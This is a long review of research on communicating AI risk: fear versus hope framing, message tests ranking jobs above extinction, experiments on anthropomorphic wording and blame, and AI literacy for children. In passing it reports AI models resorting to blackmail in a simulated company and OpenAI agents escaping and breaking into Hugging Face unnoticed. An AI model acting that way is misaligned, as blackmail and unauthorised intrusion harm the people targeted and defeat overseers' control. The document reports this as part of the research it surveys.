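Roniger suggests that the hope article did well because it convinced more people that regulation would work. Readers who learn only that a disaster is coming may conclude that nobody can stop it, and describing promising safeguards gives them something to support. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the articles' effects, because the study randomly assigned the articles but not people's beliefs about regulation. People who trust the government may say both that regulation works and that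 they want it, whichever article they read. A better experiment would give everyone the fear article and give a random half an extra paragraph on how rules reduced an earlier danger.

The study also used a single article for each emotion, and Roniger accepts that the articles differed in other ways. She describes parts of the work as exploratory and is reluctant to base firm recommendations on it.

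The result for a pause is almost the reverse of that for regulation. This makes sense because stopping development looks more attractive if nothing else seems likely to work, and less attractive if researchers already have the problem under control. Campaigns for a regulator and for a pause may therefore need different messages, even though both respond to the same danger.

Roniger's explanation agrees with decades of research on fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people, usually about their health. In a model that the communication scholar Kim Witte published in 1992, people who feel threatened then judge whether an effective response exists and whether they can carry it out. If they believe both, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, for instance by avoiding the subject. A smoker reading about lung cancer may ring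 a clinic if he believes he can quit, or stop reading if he doesn't.

In 2000, Witte and Mike Allen reviewed experiments on fear appeals and found that they did little if people saw no effective way to respond. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues did a larger review in 2015. They also found that describing a response helps, but concluded that fear appeals usually have some effect even without one.

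Research on fear appeals does not apply neatly to AI, because a reader cannot regulate AI alone the way a smoker can quit alone. To act, she has to believe that rules would work, that politicians might pass them and that her signature would make some difference. Many Americans seem to doubt at least that politicians will act. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 79% worried that the government had no plan for managing the displacement of entire industries. *Defeatism as disempowerment*, a 2026 essay, argues that people who warn about AI should avoid language that makes collective action sound pointless. This advice is consistent with the research on fear appeals, but the essay does not test it.

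### Jobs first, extinction last

Roniger kept the danger the same and varied the emotional tone, while Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues varied the danger in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to build public pressure over AI, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say openly that they want to mobilise the public, and they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish to see it come last in their test. However, they argue for several pages against leading with extinction before they present the test.

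In a survey on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents judged which ones would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children came second and scored the most consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents tended to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and those on existential risk scored lowest.

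Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The claim in the paper's summary that it did worst "across all demographics" is therefore overstated. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and the messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

### Why some theme has to come last

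The team used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), in which respondents repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of a few messages. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed 4 of the 18 messages, chosen at random. That makes 15 × 4 = 60 showings per person, or 60 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3 showings of each message. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is:

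score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

If an invented message about call-centre workers appeared 3,500 times, and respondents picked it as most compelling 1,225 times and as least compelling 525 times, its score would be (1,225 − 525) ÷ 3,500 = 0.20. Scores range from −1 to 1. If everyone picked at random, every message would score close to 0.

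Each question produces one "most" pick and one "least" pick, which cancel out. If all the messages appear equally often, their scores add up to zero, and so do the averages of the six themes. When jobs and children score above zero, other themes have to score below it, even if all 18 messages make people more willing to act.

Suppose that 5% of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 15% after reading about jobs and 10% after reading about extinction. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message even though it doubled signatures. The ranking would be the same if 4% signed after reading about jobs and 2% after reading about extinction, but both messages would then have reduced signatures. MaxDiff can't distinguish these cases because it has no control group. It can help a campaigner choose a single message, but it cannot establish the paper's conclusion that existential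 risk "fails to mobilise".

The score also subtracts a message's opponents from its supporters. A message that 20% of people find the most compelling and 45% the least compelling scores −0.25, while one that nobody feels strongly about scores 0. An organiser looking for a few thousand committed volunteers might still prefer the first message.

Each theme had only three messages, so one poorly received sentence can also lower a theme's average. This happened to mental health, where respondents disliked the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero.

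Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly. The team's focus groups cast particular doubt on the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. Worry that leads people to retrain doesn't help a campaign for new laws. A British trial from March 2026 points to a similar problem. According to Safe to Say, a website that collects message tests, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 people to descriptions of AI's harms and measured both their concern and their willingness to act. Its main finding was that how high people rank a subject among important problems is not the same as how willing they are to act on it.

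### Death, exponential growth and personal experience

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might put people off. First, people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of it make them cling harder to their existing views. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves seems unrealistic. Third, people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

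The message test was not designed to test any of these explanations, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. The ranking contains no information about exponential growth. A researcher could study that by teaching half the participants how quickly repeated doubling adds up and checking whether they find the scenario more believable than the other half do.

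The ranking gives little support to the idea that people avoid thinking about death. Weapons of mass destruction, a theme that involves death on a huge scale, scored higher than inequality or mental health. Focus group participants also kept returning to the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots, and Google searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after Raine's case became news in August 2025. Even if people shut out only the thought of their own death, a nuclear or biological attack ought to prompt that thought.

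The paper raises an awkward example, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that it credits with making the subject more salient. It responds that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That explains the film's success by personal experience, so the avoidance of death isn't needed as an explanation.

Personal experience is the explanation that best fits the ranking, since most people have had a job and know a child. But people aged 65 and over with adult children had the strongest response to messages about both jobs and children, even though most people that age have retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. Respondents may have been thinking of grandchildren, nieces or neighbours, but a personal connection that loose could explain almost any result. Mental health is also close to everyday life, but messages about it did poorly.

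Vividness may matter more than relevance to the reader. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. Concern rose after every story, but it rose significantly more after stories about an identifiable victim than after statistical ones. Readers found the victim stories more vivid, and this accounted for the difference, even though the victims were strangers. If vividness is what matters, a writer could make a catastrophe more compelling by describing what happens to one person in it. However, the study measured concern, not willingness to act.

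### The audiences campaigners look for

Seismic had earlier looked for people who would be easy to mobilise. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked low among the problems respondents considered important, behind war, climate change and unemployment. But 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should attach AI to problems that people already care about.

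In Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, respondents also answered 15 questions by placing themselves on a scale between two opposite statements. The team combined questions whose answers tended to go together, then used a statistical model to sort respondents into 20 clusters with similar views. They picked out five clusters that were more likely than average to take civic action and that were unusually worried about AI or felt their jobs were exposed to it: Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers.

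The later paper focuses on two groups. Tech-Positive Urbanites, an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, use AI a lot, often have mid-level office or technical jobs, and are twice as likely as average to think AI could soon do almost all of their work. World Guardians (apparently the group earlier called Globalist Guardians) number about 31.2 million. They are richer and slightly older, and worry more about society than about their own jobs. 60% of them want more regulation, the highest share of any group.

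The groups' labels suggest more than the survey can support. Seismic chose these groups partly because their members already worry and take part in politics, which helps explain why they look ready to act. For the same reason, a campaign might change their behaviour very little. The most popular theme also may not suit both groups. World Guardians don't feel that their jobs are especially vulnerable, and 57% of them worry about AI making decisions in war.

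The subjects people connect with AI also vary between countries. In a later Seismic survey in Sweden, published by the think tank Futurion (2026), people were most pessimistic about AI's effect on disinformation and unemployment. They expected health care to be one of the few areas to benefit.

### Why some people reject the extinction statement

The extinction message came last in the message test, but most Americans don't reject the idea of extinction from AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. People can agree with it and still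 find a message about jobs more compelling.

To find out why people disagreed, Rethink Priorities recruited another 1,101 Americans online in 2023 and asked them to explain their answers. Researchers then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and a comment could fall into several.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
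| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for instance because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was partly a reaction to the wording. Many people rejected the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, and one wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". The comparison was presumably meant to convey how serious the danger was, but it also prompted readers to rank AI against dangers they found more convincing. Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Among the younger half of those who disagreed, 43% said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half. Rethink Priorities didn't test a version without the comparison. Such a version might win over some of these people, but it might also lose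 others who needed the comparison to see that the statement was about more than job losses.

The "not yet" group often treated AI's weakness at the time as reason enough not to worry. One person pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down text messages. AI has improved enormously since 2023, so fewer people may make this objection now. To answer it, communicators would need to explain why preparations have to begin before the danger arrives.

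Only about ten people dismissed the risk as science fiction, which suggests that campaigners may worry too much about sounding like it. The true number may be higher, because people who wrote only that extinction wouldn't happen may have had the same thought. Rethink Priorities also cautions that people don't always know their own reasons, and may still disagree after someone answers their stated objection.

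### The case for saying "extinction"

Some campaigners think it is a mistake to lead with anything other than extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want governments to agree on an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Concern about jobs is a reason to fund retraining, and concern about children is a reason for age limits, but neither gives a government much reason to accept a halt. If people don't know that the danger is extinction, they will find a halt absurd.

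Trippenbach and colleagues concede part of this. They hope that outrage over a suicide linked to a chatbot could lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability laws, which could later cover catastrophic risks too. They compare this to how separate campaigns on air quality and wildlife grew into environmental policy. But they admit that the process could stop at parental controls, and that companies could portray the campaign as a moral panic. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the summary on the website of the Centre for Future Generations, one of the partners, leaves out these doubts and concludes that the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change".

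Advocates of plain speech also argue that listeners take their cue from the speaker. Soares wrote in 2025 that people react quite differently to someone who mentions extinction with embarrassment than to someone who treats it as a sensible concern. His evidence is his and his colleagues' experience of such conversations, which is hard to check, and they are likely to remember the ones that went well.

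A related argument is that people stay quiet about a risk because others do. Grace (2021), an AI researcher, describes Yudkowsky's view that people rarely act on a risk if others might judge them for being afraid, and that they mistake this reluctance for uncertainty. She doubts that it stops people from acting altogether but agrees that shame about showing fear may slow the public's response. If so, each person who speaks plainly about the risk makes it easier for others to do the same.

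Two British polls are consistent with this. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction, and estimated from their answers that 9% of the public would mention AI. In a YouGov poll the year before, about 17% picked AI from a list, even though respondents seem to have chosen fewer causes each. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people may have thought of AI but feared that writing it down would look silly. They may equally have found it plausible only once someone else suggested it. Mentioning the possibility seems to help either way, but only the first explanation supports the argument about shame.

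Others object to talk of extinction because the fear itself might do harm. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's warning that "sowing fear about hypothetical disasters" can endanger humanity rather than protect it. The survey replies that ignoring an existential threat is also risky. Which risk is greater depends on how likely the disaster is, which message tests cannot determine. Some advocates also argue that it is dishonest to talk about jobs if one's real fear is extinction, an objection that would hold even if the strategy worked.

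Campaigners could include both extinction and present harms in one message, since the University of Zurich experiments found no consistent sign that warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an American test of such a message. It begins with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves on to OpenAI's escaped agents, and finally to AI as a threat to humans in general. It ends with specific rules, such as compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", which give people the effective response that research on fear appeals recommends. To learn whether the extinction part helps, researchers would have to show some people the same message without it.

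## Do human-like words, definitions and metaphors change how people see AI?

Campaigners warning about a danger from AI also have to choose words to describe what AI does. One might write that a chatbot thinks about a question and decides on an answer, while another might write that it processes the question and produces an answer. The first description uses anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities or traits to a machine.

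Critics worry that human-like words lead people to expect too much of AI. Someone who reads that a program "understands" X-rays may trust it with a diagnosis it can't make. The linguist Emily Bender objects even to "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, because it suggests that the program perceives things. Human-like words may also frighten people, since readers who are told that a machine "decides" things may imagine it deciding to harm them.

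Human-like words may also shift blame from companies to machines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of these risks, notes that people who talk about a self-driving car's poor judgement after it causes an accident may overlook the company that built it. In the extreme case, a company could escape blame by attributing a failure to its AI "agent".

### Two versions of the same article

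All these worries depend on people seeing AI differently when a text describes it in human terms. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* The team, from New York University and Boston University, had public research funding. Between January and May 2026, it recruited Americans who had no computer science degree and had never taken a course on AI. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading three articles totalling seven or eight pages. The team excluded people who failed a reading test, leaving 815.

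Four of the five groups read neutral explanatory articles. Two groups read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. For each technology, one group got a human-like version and the other a plain one. One sentence about language models ended "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version and "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them" in the plain one. To write the plain versions, the team replaced verbs that suggest human activity and described the AI as a tool people use rather than as the one acting.

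The study's 13 outcomes covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers and human contact, how far testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be if the wording had an effect with how probable they would be if it had none. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results are five times as probable without an effect as with one. The team treated factors below 3 as inconclusive.

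With the two technologies pooled, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with factors between 3.8 and 9.2. It was inconclusive on the other outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers within 10 to 20 years. On a five-point scale, average ratings of AI's effect on society rose by 0.13 whether people read the human-like or the plain articles about language models.

This is more informative than a result that fails to reach significance, which can happen because a study is too small. But the strength of the evidence depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. Hou and colleagues assumed a typical effect of about an eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. That is larger than the effect of the extinction headlines in the University of Zurich experiments, which raised ratings by 0.28 points on such a scale.

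When the team halved the expected effect, the evidence for no effect weakened. In separate analyses of the two technologies, the number of outcomes that favoured no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The experiment makes a large immediate effect unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a small effect could matter if millions of people read such language, and that repeated exposure might have effects that one session doesn't. Their participants were English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific, whose members don't usually match the general population in age or education. Almost 89% had used a chatbot, so most already had an impression of chatbots before the study. The results may not apply to young children, who often see machines as alive.

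### What the catastrophe articles changed

The fifth group, of 97 people, read about catastrophe in excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings after leaving Google, and an Anthropic study in which AI models resorted to blackmail in a simulated company. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that one reading session could change opinions at all, because they had seen signs that it could in earlier work by Palm and colleagues.

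Afterwards, this group rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on the five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing was 0.32 points lower. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37, respectively. The evidence favoured no change in how responsible they held users and developers for harm, or in their overall expectation that AI would replace human work. For the other eight outcomes, the evidence was inconclusive.

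One of those eight is surprising because people agreed slightly less with statements about losing control, by 0.14 points, after reading about machines that escape human control. This is probably because the statements had changed. The first survey included the easily accepted claim that AI can influence people's opinions, while the second included the claim that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, and by much more (0.29 to 0.75 points) among those who had read neutral articles. People who had read about catastrophe were more worried about control than those who had read neutral articles, though Hou and colleagues do not report this comparison.

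The questions about safety testing also changed between the surveys. On these questions, the neutral groups became more confident, by 0.13 to 0.27 points, so the new questions can't explain why the catastrophe group became less confident.

Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That is plausible, but the comparison was uneven, because the catastrophe articles made alarming claims while the edits to the neutral articles were meant to leave every claim intact. The team also didn't edit the language of the catastrophe articles. To find out whether human-like verbs make a frightening message more frightening, researchers would need to compare the same warning written with and without such verbs.

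### Who gets the blame

Wording might affect blame in ways this experiment would miss, because Hou and colleagues asked participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gave wrong information about allergies and a customer had a life-threatening reaction. An article's description of such systems could lead a reader to blame the chatbot much more but still rank it below the developer.

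In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave 122 students at the University of South Carolina a story about "Dr. A.I.", a program that suggested a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people ended up in hospital and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The other version presented the program as a tool that its company had designed. The students rated each party's responsibility separately, from 1 to 100.

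On average, students held the AI about equally responsible in both versions, at 50 and 49 points. But students with little experience of AI held it more responsible when the story described it as acting for itself, while those with more experience did not. Petersen and Almor cite a similar pattern in research on robots. Factory workers found a robot more human-like when a text described it as "Paul" waiting patiently than as "UR-5" in idle mode, but technology students didn't. People who already know how a machine works may rely less on the wording to picture it.

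Petersen and Almor also report that the human-like wording reduced the company's perceived responsibility, the effect critics fear most. The evidence for this is shaky because the reduction appears only in a statistical model that takes students' experience into account. The company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher with that wording, at 72 against 69.

A stronger change in description can have a clearer effect. In an experiment in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, people assigned an AI more responsibility for a picture after reading a description of the AI as an artist rather than as an artist's tool. But blaming an AI more doesn't necessarily mean blaming its developer less. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants' blame for the AI varied significantly between conditions, while their blame for the developer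 did not.

In a lawsuit, though, any blame given to an AI has to be reassigned, because a program can't pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors first divide the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and its deployer (the organisation that put the AI into service), then divide it again without the AI. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three of them had given the AI 15%. If part of that share passes to the user or the victim, the deployer pays less than it would if it were liable for everything its system did. The paper's term for this is "blame leakage". Language that makes a machine look responsible could therefore cost a victim money even if nobody thinks better of the company.

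### "Algorithm", "robot" or "artificial intelligence"

The noun used for a system can matter too. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues compared ten labels for systems that make or support decisions, including "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". In their first experiment, 397 people each rated one label, so each label had only about 40 raters. In the second, 622 people read about a decision at work, such as the evaluation of a call-centre employee. Most read that a system with one of six labels had made the decision, and the rest read that a manager had.

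The label given to a system affected how complex people thought it was and how much they trusted it. Langer and colleagues point out that communicators could exploit this. A company might call its hiring software an "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence" depending on which makes applicants trust it more.

These experiments predate ChatGPT, and people who read "artificial intelligence" may now think of a chatbot instead of a film robot. The participants also knew very little about the system apart from its label, whereas readers in the study by Hou and colleagues had several pages of explanation, so any single word had less influence on them.

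### Definitions, amplifiers and justice

The best-known advice against human-like language comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that helps charities and campaigners choose their words. In its toolkit *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the institute advises them to avoid metaphors that imply AI "thinks", "decides" or "knows" on its own. FrameWorks wants people to see AI as a question of social justice and to support regulating it, so it judges a message partly by whether the message moves people towards these views.

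The research behind the toolkit, reported in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), began with a pilot survey in which 250 people each read one of five definitions of AI. One described AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. Another added that AI has no human-like awareness or consciousness. Only 21% said the definition had changed their understanding of AI. FrameWorks also found that people's answers to factual questions improved, but everyone read a definition, so there was no comparison group.

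The main tests included a comparison group that read nothing. In three waves between July 2022 and March 2023, 7,867 American adults were either in that group or read one of 32 short messages, with about 225 people per message if the groups were equal in size. Several messages used metaphors. One compared AI to an amplifier because it boosts the biases in its data, and another compared it to an echo because it repeats them. The table shows FrameWorks' published results as the percentage change from the comparison group.

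| Message | Published effect |
|---|---|
| Definition of AI | No figure |
| AI amplifies bias | Belief that AI is unbiased: −3.99. Belief that biased AI causes harm: +3.57 (marginal) |
| AI echoes bias | Belief that biased generative AI causes harm: +1.75 (not significant) |
| AI echoes the interests of powerful people | Belief that biased generative AI causes harm: +6.50 |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | Belief that AI doesn't need humans: −4.42 and −6.23 (one of them marginal) |
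| Value of justice | No figure |

These effects are small, and some may be due to chance. FrameWorks tested 32 messages on several outcomes each and doesn't mention adjusting for the number of comparisons. It counts results with P values between 0.05 and 0.10 as marginal and says it doesn't usually base recommendations on them alone.

FrameWorks reports that the justice message helped people see how biased AI harms communities of colour and people on low incomes, but doesn't say by how much. It acknowledges that a definition alone doesn't seem enough to make people understand that AI can be biased.

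Some messages also gave readers the answer to the question that followed. The justice message stated that AI was causing disproportionate harm to Black, Brown and low-income communities. Readers were then asked whether biased AI could harm racial and ethnic minorities. Those who agreed may have learned something, or may only have been repeating what they had read half a minute earlier.

The biggest gap is in the results on policy support. According to FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, every wave included questions about support for rules such as independent audits of the data companies use to train AI, but neither the supplement nor the main report gives the results. The toolkit nevertheless claims that presenting AI as an issue of power increases support for regulation. The published evidence for this comes from before-and-after interviews with a few dozen people, in which participants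 suggested more regulation after reading such a message.

### Can both be right?

FrameWorks advises campaigners to drop human-like language, but Hou and colleagues found that dropping it made little immediate difference. The advice and the finding don't contradict each other, because the two studies tested different things. FrameWorks compared people who had read an explanation with people who had read nothing, and did not compare "thinks" with "processes". Hou and colleagues gave everyone an explanation and varied the verbs.

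Stating explicitly that AI has no consciousness probably affects how people see AI more than changing a verb does. Most people who read that a model "thinks" may take it as a figure of speech, as they do when a neighbour complains that her car doesn't want to start. An explicit statement is harder to overlook, and it contradicts what some readers believe.

The studies also measured different outcomes. FrameWorks asked whether AI can think like a human, feel emotions or develop a consciousness, which are the beliefs that human-like verbs seem most likely to encourage. Hou and colleagues asked instead about jobs, safety testing and society, which are less directly related to the wording. In other experiments on AI messages, the beliefs most directly related to the text changed most, so the verbs could plausibly affect ideas about machine minds without affecting opinions on safety testing.

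The dates may also explain part of the difference. FrameWorks finished its surveys about four months after the release of ChatGPT, when many people had never used a chatbot. If Petersen and Almor are right that experience protects people from the effects of wording, the same messages would have less effect now. These studies can't confirm that, because FrameWorks hasn't published a repeat of its surveys. A new experiment could combine the two designs by giving people the same short text with human-like verbs, with plain verbs, or with plain verbs and a statement that AI isn't conscious.

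For now, the best reason to avoid "thinks" is that the writer believes it misdescribes the machine. Choosing another word is unlikely to make readers noticeably calmer or more supportive of regulation.

### A pattern finder that takes action

The definition FrameWorks recommends also has to be accurate. It fits the systems FrameWorks mostly writes about, such as software that estimates where crime will happen or which children may enter foster care. These systems find patterns in old records and produce a score, and an official then decides what to do with it.

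This definition suits AI agents less well. An agent can work for hours without a person approving each step. It writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries something else. Patterns in data helped to produce this behaviour, but a reader who knows only about the patterns would not expect it. The toolkit's version of the definition adds that AI uses patterns to "make predictions or support decisions", which still suggests that a person decides. FrameWorks also offers campaigners a sample message in which humans are "required to interpret AI results and put them to use". Humans were not required in this way when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the break-in initially went unnoticed.

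FrameWorks values the definition partly because it calms people. In focus groups and interviews, people who had said that AI might take over society seemed reassured to read that it isn't conscious. But a program can escape control without being conscious, as a computer virus can. FrameWorks treats the fear that AI is an existential threat as a misconception to correct, but experts disagree about that threat, and a definition can't settle the question. FrameWorks concedes that its wording leaves out technical detail, and that calling AI unconscious may make it seem objective and free of error.

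In an opinion piece for The Contrarian, a member of the FrameWorks team defends the approach and criticises politicians for speaking of the Hugging Face "agents" as if they had emotions and motives. The writer argues that such talk leads to proposals for keeping out or punishing rogue machines, when lawmakers should be regulating the companies that build them. The warning against attributing motives to machines is sensible, but the piece cites no experiment in which the word "agent" changed anyone's view of regulation. "Agent" is also the industry's ordinary term, and avoiding it makes the incident harder to explain.

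Plain language can also mislead. Hou and colleagues' rule for their plain articles was to present AI as a tool that people use. Under that rule, the break-in would become "people used AI to break into Hugging Face", and readers would conclude that someone at OpenAI had planned it. "OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test" names the company responsible and still makes clear that the software took the action. A definition could do the same by describing an agent as a program that chooses many of its own steps towards a goal people give it. "Chooses" is a human-like word, but "carries out" would hide the fact that nobody selected those steps in advance.

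## How can advanced AI be explained to children?

People who explain AI to children need to know what the children already believe about it. A young child who is told that a program "chooses" its next step may take the word literally and think the program wants something, while most adults can read the same word without imagining this.

### Not alive, but thinking for itself

*Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025) summarises earlier research on what children believe about AI. Three- and four-year-olds are more likely than older children to think that a machine has emotions or intentions if it responds to them. Children between 5 and 12 tend to see generative AI, which writes text and makes pictures, as a tool for producing things rather than as something that can feel. But older children don't always understand how AI works better than younger ones do, so a teacher can't assume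 that a 12-year-old understands it.

For *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) questioned 37 American children aged 6 to 10 about a "SmartBot". (This is a different Langer from the one who compared labels for AI systems.) The children first watched a researcher ask the SmartBot for a story about outer space and a picture of a golden retriever, and it produced both on the spot. The table shows how many of them later agreed with six statements about it.

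| Statement about the SmartBot | Children who agreed, out of 37 |
|---|---|
| It is alive | 2 |
| It has feelings | 8 |
| It always gives correct information | 8 |
| It makes decisions | 18 |
| It thinks for itself | 18 |
| It chooses to do things | 19 |

Almost all the children knew the SmartBot wasn't alive, yet about half believed it thought for itself. These beliefs don't necessarily conflict, and a child who holds both may find AI agents easier to understand than one who thinks a machine can only do exactly what someone tells it.

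Eight out of 37 is 22%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 37%. The families had volunteered to hear about research at a university, and nearly three-quarters of them earned at least $100,000 a year. The team found no link between these beliefs and age, but with so few children it could easily have missed a weak one.

Langer and colleagues also report that children credited the SmartBot with about as much ability to think and decide as a human teacher, "Ms. Shelby". That comparison looks unreliable. When asked whether Ms. Shelby was alive, had feelings, had friends and could take offence, the children gave her an average score of 0.54, although a real teacher should score close to 1. They may have thought of her as a character in a story.

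What adults tell children about a machine can change how much they trust it. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed 287 children aged 6 to 9 humanoid robots that looked identical. They told the children that a robot could think and perceive, had social and emotional abilities, had bodily abilities, or had none of these. Children began to judge the robots differently between the ages of 7 and 8, and the differences grew with age. Children trusted the thinking robot more than the emotional one on factual questions, but not on social ones.

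Adults in the experiment by Hou and colleagues barely reacted to human-like verbs. The children heard much more explicit descriptions and had no other way to tell the robots apart. Their choices were sensible but depended on claims they couldn't check. An advertisement that calls a chatbot clever might influence an 8-year-old in the same way.

Written warnings seem to help the youngest children least. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, finds that the children who learn about a chatbot's limits from its disclaimers are mostly in the developmental stages that the psychologist Jean Piaget dated from about age 7. The review reports no such awareness in younger children, but it cites only two studies on this point.

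Having an adult present may help younger children understand AI more than a disclaimer would. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), children made up stories with a chatbot, with a parent and with both, while researchers studied their behaviour and brain responses. The study suggests that designers should encourage parents to join in briefly, and build in short conversations about what the system can and can't do.

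### What schools plan to teach about risk

The newest international guide for schools is *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), an OECD and European Union framework for AI literacy, or the knowledge and skills needed to understand, use and judge AI systems. Announcing the final version, Rowe (2026) reports that more than 2,000 people commented on the 2025 draft. CodeAI, an American non-profit formerly called Code.org and partly funded by technology companies, supported the work.

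The framework has 19 competences in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels. According to the German edition, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (OECD and European Union, 2026), these levels do not correspond to ages or school years, because children start with different amounts of experience.

At the basic level, children learn that training data can be biased, that they should check AI's answers, and that phrases such as "AI thinks" can mislead. At the intermediate level, they discuss why facial recognition works better for some groups than others, and how using AI can have unintended effects. Advanced learners examine how a chatbot's flattery or "streak" counts might keep people using it.

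AI4K12, an American project, arranges its material by school year instead. It has five "big ideas", which GovTech's *Advisory Group Promotes 5 Big Ideas in AI for K-12 Schools* lists in plain words:

- Computers perceive the world using sensors.
- AI agents keep representations of the world and reason with them.
- Computers can learn from data.
- Agents need many kinds of knowledge to interact naturally with people.
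- AI can affect society in good and bad ways.

The fifth idea deals most directly with risk. The table gives examples from AI4K12's *Draft Big Idea 5* (2022), with the usual ages for each group of school years.

| School years | Usual ages | What children learn about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten to grade 2 | 5 to 8 | A computer's decision can suit most people but harm others |
| Grades 3 to 5 | 8 to 11 | Some AI works less well for certain groups; fake images can undermine trust |
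| Grades 6 to 8 | 11 to 14 | Designers' aims can conflict with users' interests; AI makes surveillance cheaper |
| Grades 9 to 12 | 14 to 18 | Biased systems can affect hiring and health care; some uses of AI need regulation |

The youngest group learns about fairness through an exercise in sharing 10 sweets among 15 pupils. AI4K12 released the chart three weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the chart mentions large language models only once, in a question about homework. AI4K12's *Grade Band Progression Charts* still presents the material for all five ideas as drafts open for comment. CSTA and AI4K12's report *AI Priorities for All K-12 Students* recommends that younger pupils compare human intelligence with AI.

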